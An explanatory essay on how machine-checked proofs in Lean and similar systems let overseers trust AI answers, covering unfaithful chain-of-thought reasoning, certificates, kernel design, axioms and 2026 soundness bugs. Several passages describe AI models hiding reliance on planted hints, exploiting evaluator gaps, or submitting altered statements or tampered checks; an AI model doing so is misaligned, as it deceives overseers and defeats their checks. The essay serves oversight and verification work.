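# What machine-checked formal proofs assure about AI answers

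## Answers that follow from their stated steps, and formal proof as the strictest kind

A proof assistant is a computer program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and then checks the proofs. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. Each has a small component, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of a fixed logic. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*). In March 2026, Mathlib, the library that Lean's users have built together, contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions, according to the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026).

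Mathematicians adopted these programs to catch their own mistakes, and the programs can also check proofs from AI systems. If the kernel accepts an AI's proof, a person can accept the result without trusting the AI. How much assurance this gives depends on a few assumptions outside the proof, which deserve as much attention as the proof itself.

### The overseer's problem

An overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to rely on an AI's answer. An overseer able to work out the answer alone can check it by redoing the work and comparing the results. This check isn't possible for answers the overseer could not have produced.

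In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a scope, some papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a full review would take them months, and they doubted whether they could judge some of the results at all.

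Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme case. In the summer of 2026, a group of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a proof of it in Lean. Anthropic says humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself, but reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take five months.

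Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem before AI. No researcher can verify every result that new work builds on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". Readers have no comparable reputation to rely on when an AI system produces thirty thousand intermediate theorems in eleven days.

### Judging the answer or judging the steps

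People who train language models distinguish two kinds of feedback. Outcome-based supervision rewards a model only for a correct final answer, while process-based supervision rewards each sound step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes five steps and goes wrong at the third. Outcome-based supervision penalizes the whole sequence without identifying the faulty step, whereas process-based supervision identifies step three. The same distinction applies when an overseer decides whether to rely on a finished answer.

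Judging by outcome requires someone who already knows the right answer or can recognise it on sight. It also accepts right answers reached by wrong steps. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method gives wrong answers for most other fractions.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often language models reach correct answers through faulty steps. They trained models on grade-school word problems in several ways, some using final answers alone and some using worked solutions by humans. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters. In one comparison, final-answer error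 was nearly the same for the model trained on final answers (16.6%) and the model trained to imitate human solutions (14.8%), but their trace errors were 12.4% and 4.4%. About one in eight of the first model's correct answers therefore had a faulty step in the solution, which a test of final answers would not have caught.

The trace figures are noisy: the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree on the mistake and 22.8% if one rater is enough. The pattern still held across most of the models, and Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires feedback on steps, or a learned reward model that imitates such feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a larger advantage for step-level training on a harder set of problems. A grader trained on steps was better at picking the best of 500 candidate solutions than graders trained on outcomes, at every amount of training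 data. Part of the gap came from solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which a check of final answers counts as good. The paper acknowledges that its problem set probably exaggerates this weakness.

The question is easier to study in grade-school arithmetic, where the right answer is always available. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) addressed tasks where it isn't. The paper argued that as tasks grow harder to evaluate, outcome-based feedback may give models an incentive to deceive, because they can earn reward by exploiting what the evaluator misses. It proposed supervising steps that humans understand, but predicted that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would eventually perform better.

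### Written steps may not be the cause of the answer

Judging the steps helps only if the answer depends on them. Language models usually write free-form reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is often not a record of how the model reached its conclusion, though it is natural to read it as one.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as P → C → A, where P is the prompt, C is the written reasoning and A is the answer. The prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly, P → A. The written reasoning can then look sufficient and agree with the answer every time, even though the model answers directly from the prompt.

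Experimenters look for the shortcut by altering the reasoning or the prompt. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard tests. In one, experimenters ask for the answer without any reasoning and compare it with the answer given after reasoning. In another, they insert a mistake into the reasoning; if the answer doesn't change, it probably did not depend on that step. In a third, they replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. Other tests plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer. Models often follow the hint and then write a justification that doesn't mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time.

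Written reasoning can still be useful. The hint experiments are designed so that the model doesn't need its reasoning to answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model does need it. The paper also notes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An overseer who sees only the text cannot easily tell performative reasoning from reasoning the model needed.

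### Five designs, by how much of the link is checked

An overseer would like an answer that demonstrably follows from its stated steps. Designs for AI systems differ in how much of the link between the steps and the answer is checked.

Free-form reasoning is the least strict kind. The model writes some text and then an answer, and nothing checks that the answer follows from the text. A reader may find the text convincing, but that doesn't show that the answer follows from it.

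The next level up is reasoning that another model grades step by step. These grades are useful if the grader is good, but a grader can reward the wrong thing. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared training a small language model with deterministic checks on its intermediate claims and training it with scores from another model, GPT-4o-mini. The model trained on scores often drifted into an informal, thinking-out-loud style. The paper suggests that the grader may have treated self-questioning prose as a sign of care and paid less attention to whether the claims were true. This is a qualitative observation about a weak grader from 2024, and a current model would surely do better, but the overseer would still have to trust its judgement.

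If a model writes code and a computer runs it, the output is guaranteed to follow from the steps in the code. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) uses the results of running code to give feedback on a model's steps, because learned graders often fail to generalize from one kind of task to another. Running a program doesn't show that it computes the right thing, however, and testing it helps only on inputs whose correct output is known by other means. Some questions also can't be expressed in code. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that translating a model's reasoning into symbols avoids unfaithfulness on structured tasks but isn't feasible on open-ended ones.

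A certifying algorithm goes further by supplying a reason to believe each particular output. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard account. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, which the user must take on trust. A certifying program returns *y* with a certificate *w*, also called a witness. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, takes *x*, *y* and *w*, and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

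One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a user asks for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. The program returns 18, with the certificate (4, −5). The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can exceed 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program found 4 and −5, or why such a pair always exists. McConnell and colleagues stress that the method protects the user against errors in the algorithm as well as in the code.

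The checker in this example verified a sum and two divisions, but the reader still had to infer from them that 18 is the greatest common divisor. Checkers were usually assumed to be correct because they are short and their logic is simple. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) replaced that assumption with formal proofs that the checkers are correct, so each accepted output comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Beyer's *Certifying Software Verification* (2025) applies the idea to tools that verify software, which can produce witnesses for their verdicts.

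The strictest kind is the kernel-checked proof, where the certificate is a complete proof and the checker is the kernel. Freer and Subramanian compare it to cryptography, where a small trusted verifier checks the claims of a prover who may be dishonest. In Lean, the prover can be a human, an automated search procedure or an AI, but it must deliver a proof in the kernel's own language. The kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++ in the reference version, only checks that proof. According to the Lean manual, bugs in the software that helps to build proofs therefore don't affect correctness, because the kernel examines whatever that software produces. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once. The certificate above covers only 252 and 198, but a Lean proof can establish that the procedure returns the greatest common divisor for every pair of whole numbers.

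With free-form text, a reader has to ask whether the stated steps *caused* the answer. Executing the steps to produce the answer guarantees that they did. With certificates and proofs, the cause doesn't matter, because the test is whether the steps *entail* the answer. If they do, the answer must be true, no matter who wrote the steps or why.

### Finding and checking

All this is useful mainly because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Factoring is the clearest example.

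The number 8,051 is composite, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes twenty-three attempts, but someone who already has both factors can confirm that the number is composite with one multiplication, so the pair serves as a certificate.

The gap between finding factors and checking them grows much wider with larger numbers. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the same kind of number as those that protect internet traffic, but smaller. Weis (2026) factored it with Claude's help and posted both factors in full in *RSA-896* on September 19, 2026. Each has 135 digits; the smaller ends in 919 and the larger in 489. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for thirty years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking them takes one multiplication,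 which by the method children learn at school is 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits. That would take a few days with a pencil or a tiny fraction of a second on a laptop. The last three digits are easy to check by hand, since 919 × 489 = 449,391 and RSA-896 ends in 391.

The check must confirm that both factors are greater than 1, since otherwise 1 × 7 would pass as proof that 7 is composite. The multiplication proves only that RSA-896 is composite, not that the two factors are themselves prime.

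Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. People think it is because no publicly known method does it quickly. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) reported that at the start of December 2026, RSA-896 was still the public factoring record and the commonly used 2048-bit size remained unbroken. A few days earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had rejected rumours that an AI company had a practical fast method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

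This is related to P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, which is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026). The original case was proofs. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines (retold in 新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). On November 24, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. P versus NP itself is still open.

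It matters to an overseer whether an answer comes with a certificate she has the time and resources to check, and many answers don't. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but also of many problems for which nobody has found a suitable certificate. They describe inventing certificates as an art that is still developing.

### What makes formal proof the limiting case

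As answers move from free-form text to stricter formats, less of the link between steps and answer goes unchecked. Formal proof is the limiting case because none of the link goes unchecked. Where a mathematician writes "clearly", the formal proof must contain the inference itself, or software must fill it in before the kernel checks the proof. The kernel checks each step by rule and rejects the proof if a step is missing, however plausible the argument, persuasive the explanation or excellent the prover's record.

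Meeting the strictest standard of proof does not make a theorem worth having. The Simons Foundation quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as observing that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

An accepted proof shows that the theorem follows, but a rejected or missing proof does not show that the claim is false. If someone offers 83 and 99 as factors to prove that 8,051 is composite, the check fails because their product is 8,217, yet 8,051 is still composite. McConnell and colleagues note that a failed check may mean either that the output is wrong or that the certificate for a correct output is bad. Proofs can also be hard to find, and Freer and Subramanian separate the question of whether a proof exists from whether anyone can find it. Gödel showed that any consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. Establishing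 that a claim is false requires an accepted proof of its negation.

In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model worked at length on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. It obtained a strong partial result but no proof, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. By November, mathematicians and AI had together produced a proof, as 张 mentions. A long failed search by a strong prover may reasonably lower someone's confidence in a claim, but that is an inference about the prover's abilities, and the kernel provides no evidence for it.

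### From "the checker accepted it" to "the claim is true"

The overseer wants to know whether a claim is true. If the kernel has accepted a proof of it, she still needs four premises to conclude that the claim is true.

- **P1.** The checker accepts only what its logic allows, and that logic is consistent.
- **P2.** The formal statement means the claim.
- **P3.** What the checker checked is what the prover submitted as a proof of that statement.
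- **P4.** Where the claim goes beyond pure mathematics, the assumptions in the formal statement hold of the world.
- **Conclusion.** The claim is true.

Factoring shows how each of P1 to P4 can fail. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a company's encryption key is unsafe, and an AI offers two factors as evidence. If the multiplication software has a bug, P1 fails. If the check doesn't require factors greater than 1, passing it doesn't establish that the number is composite, and P2 fails. If somebody swaps in an easier number before the check runs, the arithmetic is correct but applies to the wrong number, and P3 fails. If the company's server no longer uses the key that the overseer has on file, P4 fails, because the number on file is composite but the conclusion about the company is wrong.

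P1 requires consistency because a logic that proves both a statement and its negation can prove anything, and acceptance would then carry no information. Consistency is enough for a claim that every number passes some mechanical test. If such a claim were false, some particular number would fail the test, and the logic could prove that failure by plain calculation, so a proof of the claim would make the logic inconsistent. For a claim that a number with some property *exists*, one must also believe that the axioms are true of the numbers, because a consistent logic can in principle prove such a claim when there is no such number. Few mathematicians worry about this in Lean, where most proofs use three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics takes for granted.

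The kernel can't help with P2, because it compares a proof with a formal statement and has no access to what anyone meant by that statement. For the VP ≠ VNP result, Lean verified all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof, but as 新智元 points out, people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, with no assumption missing and no definition altered.

P3 is separate from P2 because an overseer might write a perfect formal statement and then receive a file in which the prover has proved a slightly different one or tampered with the checking. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends a tool called comparator. The overseer writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation,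 replays it through the kernel or another checker, and confirms that the theorem it proves matches the one in the trusted file. The manual adds that this result is meaningful only if the statement in the trusted file is correct, so P3 depends on P2.

A theorem about numbers doesn't need P4, but a claim about a bridge, a medicine or a computer network may depend mostly on it. For example, a proof can show that a design bears a given load if the steel has a given strength, but somebody has to test the steel to find out whether it has that strength.

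Neither the four premises nor the conclusion is about how the prover reasoned. This makes the method work well with untrusted AI, because the overseer can use a proof without knowing the system's motives or habits. The factors of RSA-896 would multiply to the same number even if Weis had found them by luck or stolen them. For the same reason, a valid proof is no evidence that the written reasoning beside it describes how the system found the proof, or that the system will be reliable on a question where it can't offer one.

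## How a proof assistant checks every step

The kernel can be small and still check proofs from any branch of mathematics because it only does type checking.

### Propositions as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages every expression has a type. The number 7 has type `Nat`, for natural number, and a function that squares natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. Before the program runs, a type checker checks that every function gets an argument of the right type, so it rejects an attempt to square the word "seven".

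Lean treats proofs the same way. A proposition is a type, and its members are its proofs. Freer and Subramanian define proving a proposition P as constructing a term *t* of type P, written *t* : P. A term is an expression in Lean's core language.

Each logical connective then becomes a way of building types. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. `False` is a type with no members, and "not p" means "if p then `False`". A proof that every natural number has some property is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property. A proof that something exists contains an example of it. If "n is odd" means that some k satisfies n = 2k + 1, then a proof that 3 is odd consists of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

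Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. Some of them think a proposition really is the type of its proofs, but Lean users don't have to agree. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that they can instead treat the correspondence as a coding trick that represents a true proposition as a type with one member and a false one as an empty type.

### A proof of "if p and q, then q and p"

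Here is a small theorem in Lean, with a proof:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement. `Prop` is the type of propositions and ∧ means "and". The remaining lines are tactics, commands that build the proof piece by piece while Lean displays what is left to prove. The initial goal is `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. The tactic `intro h` assumes `p ∧ q`, names the assumption `h`, and leaves the goal `q ∧ p`. `And.intro` builds a proof of a conjunction from proofs of its two halves, so applying it leaves two goals, `q` and `p`. The right half of `h` proves `q` and the left half proves `p`.

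The tactics produce this term, in which the @ sign marks a name followed by all of its arguments:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The term is a function that takes a pair and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel receives the statement and the term, but not the tactics. It works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. It already has the types of three constants on record. For any propositions *a* and *b*, `And.left` turns a proof of `a ∧ b` into a proof of `a`, `And.right` turns it into a proof of `b`, and `And.intro` turns a proof of `a` and a proof of `b` into a proof of `a ∧ b`.

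| Part of the term | Rule the kernel applies | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | A variable has the type given where the function introduces it | `p ∧ q` |
| `@And.right p q h` | Application: this function takes a proof of `p ∧ q`, and `h` has that type | `q` |
| `@And.left p q h` | Application, in the same way | `p` |
| `@And.intro q p (…) (…)` | Application: the arguments must have types `q` and `p`, in that order, and they do | `q ∧ p` |
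| the whole function | Abstraction: if the body has type B whenever `h` has type A, the function has type A → B | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, for all `p` and `q` |

The last type matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the prover had put `@And.left p q h` first, the kernel would have found a proof of `p` where `And.intro` requires a proof of `q` and rejected the term.

Longer proofs are built from the same forms of expression as the short theorem above. Carneiro (2024) gives a formal account of Lean's theory that uses only six: variables, sorts such as `Prop`, named constants, applications, functions and "for all" types. The theorem contains all six.

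The kernel can also compute, so it accepts two types as matching if they come out the same after calculation, even if they are written differently. Freer and Subramanian use this to prove that a one-bit cipher works. The cipher returns "true" if the message bit and the key bit differ and "false" if they agree, and the theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key restores the message. The proof splits into the four combinations of message and key, and in each case the kernel evaluates both sides of the equation and gets the same bit.

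The kernel also has a rule of induction for natural numbers, which lets a finite term cover infinitely many cases. The rule takes a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for *n* into a proof for *n* + 1, and returns a proof for every *n*. De Moura's slides on Lean use this rule to prove that twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is n(n + 1). For 0, both sides are 0. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 2(n + 1) to the left side, and n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), which is the formula's value for *n* + 1. The kernel checks these two pieces without testing the formula number by number.

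### From the source file to an accepted theorem

People and AI systems rarely write large proofs as raw terms. They write source files that use notation and tactics. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes these files in stages. A parser turns the file into a syntax tree. Then a large program called the elaborator translates the tree into the core language. It expands notation, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the writer left out, such as the `p` and `q` after `And.right`. It must also rebuild each recursive definition from simpler principles that guarantee the recursion ends, because the core language has no general recursive definitions. The kernel checks the result, and Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the stock of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

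A tactic can be any program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that even an arbitrarily complex tactic doesn't enlarge the trusted base. An AI prover doesn't enlarge it either.

The elaborator translates both the statement and the proof, and its mistakes in the statement matter more. In October 2025 a user of Lean's chat forum asked whether the elaborator was trusted code. Henrik Böving answered (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) that it isn't in the usual sense, since the trusted code is whatever decides if a core-language expression has the right type. He added that the elaborator could well mistranslate a statement. The kernel would then correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

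Trusting the check therefore means trusting the logic, the kernel and everything the kernel depends on: the compiler that built it, its library for arithmetic on large numbers, the operating system and the hardware. These parts occasionally fail. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug that let the kernel accept a false disproof of a famous conjecture.

Lean is so extensible that a program in an imported file can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. A separate tool, `lean4checker`, guards against this by rechecking the stored theorems with the kernel.

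### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom in Lean is a name with a type but no term defining it. The kernel checks that the type makes sense, and then any proof may use the name as if it were a proof. Lean's textbook shows the danger by declaring an axiom called `unsound` whose type is `False`. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `False.elim unsound` is now a proof that 1 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because 1 = 0 does follow from the axiom.

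The remedy is to look at the list. The command `#print axioms and_swap` reports every axiom behind a theorem, including those that enter through other theorems. For `and_swap` there are none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three:

- *Propositional extensionality* (`propext`) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- *Quotient soundness* (`Quot.sound`) makes equivalent things equal once someone has decided to merge them. One can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers this way, by letting both (5, 3) and (4, 2) stand for 2.
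- *Choice* (`Classical.choice`) supplies an element of any type that has one, without indicating which. It allows proofs that something exists when nobody can produce an example.

Any other name on the list is worth checking, and the most common is `sorryAx`. People who are partway through a proof write `sorry` where a piece is missing, and Lean fills the gap with this axiom, which can prove any statement. This helps when planning a long proof, but the gap is easy to miss later. According to the Lean manual, the editor shows its blue double check marks beside a theorem even when it depends on an earlier theorem that contains a `sorry`. Freer and Subramanian point out that a language model working only to get code to compile may insert `sorry` with no intent to deceive. The axiom list includes `sorryAx` whatever the reason for the `sorry`.

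### Proof by compiled computation

Some proofs include a calculation too long for the kernel to check. The noperthedron is unusual among convex solids because no straight hole through it is wide enough for a copy of it to pass. The proof of this divides the possible positions into about 18.7 million regions and checks each one. According to Freer and Subramanian, the Lean version was complete in March 2026 except for this calculation, which still had a `sorry` placeholder in its place.

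Lean has two ways to handle a calculation like this. Both start from a procedure that returns yes or no and a proof that "yes" implies the statement. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the procedure by its own rules, which is slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. According to Freer and Subramanian, this can be up to 10,000 times faster. Since version 4.29, each compiled calculation gets its own axiom, with `_native` in the name, which appears in the list of axioms.

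Using `native_decide` makes the trusted base much larger, because it adds the compiler and every place where a library substitutes a fast routine for a mathematical definition. If the routine and the definition disagree on even one input, a prover can exploit the difference to prove something false. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, as a participant in the Zulip Chat Archive noted in December 2025.

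Two number theory papers from 2026 take different approaches. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* tests the conjecture that three powerful numbers never occur in a row. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice. The proof does not use `native_decide` and splits the search into chunks small enough for the kernel. The search leaves seven candidates, and the proof eliminates each by showing that a neighbouring number is not powerful. For the smallest candidate, 25, both 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³ are powerful, but 26 = 2 × 13 is not.

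*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) instead runs 25 large checks outside the kernel, and states plainly what a reader must then trust: the kernel, the axioms (including two published results that the formal proof assumes), Lean's compiler and interpreter with the library code they call, and the formal statement. The paper also confirms that none of its own definitions used in the 25 checks has a substitute routine attached. Independent checkers can't repeat these evaluations because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Running the checks this way seems reasonable when the alternative is no formal proof at all, as long as the axiom list shows that it was done.

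### Storing the proof or protecting the theorem

Lean keeps the proof term of every theorem and can export the terms to a file. Anyone can then check the file with a different program on a different machine. Logicians call this property the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s. Rocq meets it too. Lean's independent checkers include nanoda, written in Rust, and one written in Lean itself, which *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), the hope is that a bug in one checker won't be in the other.

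Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, found a way to do without stored proofs in the 1970s. His system was called LCF, and he designed the programming language ML to support it. In an LCF system "theorem" is a protected data type. A small module contains one function for each rule of inference, and only these functions can create a value of that type. The swap theorem then takes five function calls. In the results below, whatever stands left of the ⊢ sign is an assumption, and the right side follows from it:

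```
assume p ∧ q              p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q
take the right half       p ∧ q ⊢ q
take the left half        p ∧ q ⊢ p
join the two              p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p
discharge the assumption        ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

Each call to a kernel function makes a new theorem from earlier ones, and the system can then discard the steps that produced it. Other code may call these functions in any order, but ML's type checker prevents it from creating a theorem without them. The ML compiler is therefore part of the trusted base. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light all follow this design.

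Not storing proof objects saves a great deal of memory. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls them unnecessary and argues that systems built without them are also safer. LCF-style systems also tend to start from a smaller logic. In Isabelle, recursive data types come from constructions that its developers derived outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, whereas Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such types.

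An overseer who receives a proof as a stored term needs only a checker to verify it. If the proof comes from a plain LCF system, she has to rerun the prover's script in her own copy of the system, including any slow search the script contains.

Breitner tried to combine the designs in the summer of 2026. With Claude's help, he modified nanoda so that it also built an LCF-style theorem in set theory to justify each step in checking a Lean proof. For example, if the checker found that a term *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that the set representing *e* was a member of the set representing *t*. The program checked a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

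### What acceptance means

The slogan on Lean's home page is that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". A more careful version appears in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports on a verification project in cryptography: the guarantee is that a formal claim has a formal proof from the axioms and rules of the system. Suppose the kernel accepts a proof of a statement S, and the axiom list shows A₁ to Aₙ. Then, if the trusted base works,

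A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ S

which means that S is derivable from those axioms by the rules of Lean's logic, with every word in S carrying its formal definition. It makes no difference which derivation the prover found, since Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable.

Concluding that a derivable statement is true requires some confidence in the logic. Most mathematicians use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their benchmark. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. Equiconsistent means that if either theory is free of contradiction, so is the other.

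Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, ask whether this is enough. They imagine a mathematician who accepts those set-theoretic axioms and is shown a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. She knows that Lean is consistent, but for a claim of this kind, a proof in a consistent system does not guarantee that it is true. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the enlarged theory proves the false statement that a contradiction can be derived from ZFC.

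Bresolin and Mamino closed this gap by proving that Lean and the set theory have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, under the usual translation of statements. The mathematician can therefore believe the twin prime conjecture on the basis of the Lean proof. The result covers much of everyday mathematics, because sets of whole numbers can encode real numbers, but it does not extend to statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

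### Why a consistency proof needs a stronger theory

If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when someone adds the claim that it isn't. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. If a theory is consistent, has axioms that a machine can list and includes enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC therefore can't refute the added claim.

Proofs in such a theory T are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a mechanical test can check whether the number x encodes a proof of y. The consistency of T, or Con(T), is then the arithmetic statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel also constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "no number encodes a proof of G".

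1. Suppose T proves G. Some number encodes that proof, and T can confirm this by calculation. T therefore also proves that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so T is inconsistent.
2. Hence, if T is consistent, G has no proof in T. But that is what G asserts, so Con(T) implies G.
3. This reasoning is elementary enough for T itself to contain it, so T proves "Con(T) implies G".
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

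A self-issued certificate would be worth little anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, its own consistency included.

Proofs of a theory's consistency therefore have to come from outside it, usually from a stronger theory. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that a fragment of Lean's logic proves that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. The fragment uses none of Lean's three standard axioms and adds only the assumption that every proposition is either true or false. By Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot prove that the fragment is consistent, unless ZF is itself inconsistent.

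In October 2026 Lean began shipping a kernel called con-leche, which is written in Lean and comes with a proof of its consistency. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The proof assumes that a set theory is consistent, so it does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, an interpretation that makes all the accepted theorems true together. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The result rules out errors from programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, though the compiler and runtime beneath it could still have bugs. Mathematicians have worked with such set theory axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is the evidence that the set theory is consistent.

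## Errors in the checker itself

Premise P1 requires a consistent logic and a program that applies its rules correctly. The case for the logic is strong, but the kernel, like any software, can have bugs. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to let a prover prove anything, because every statement follows once the kernel accepts a proof of `False`.

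For many years people found very few of these bugs in Lean, according to Breitner. That changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them.

### The record of 2026

A researcher using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Lean's bugs are more useful for judging P1, because several other programs can check Lean proofs and the bug reports usually record how those programs did.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a minor bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already has cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs.

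Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

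The disproof was invalid. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

The kernel failed to check part of the definitions of nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if its definition uses the new type as a parameter of an existing one, as when a tree is defined as a list of smaller trees. De Moura describes the failure as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

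Nanoda did make the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a name in a different part of the proof language, and Kumar's proof got through both gaps. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean's official note (2026) therefore advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

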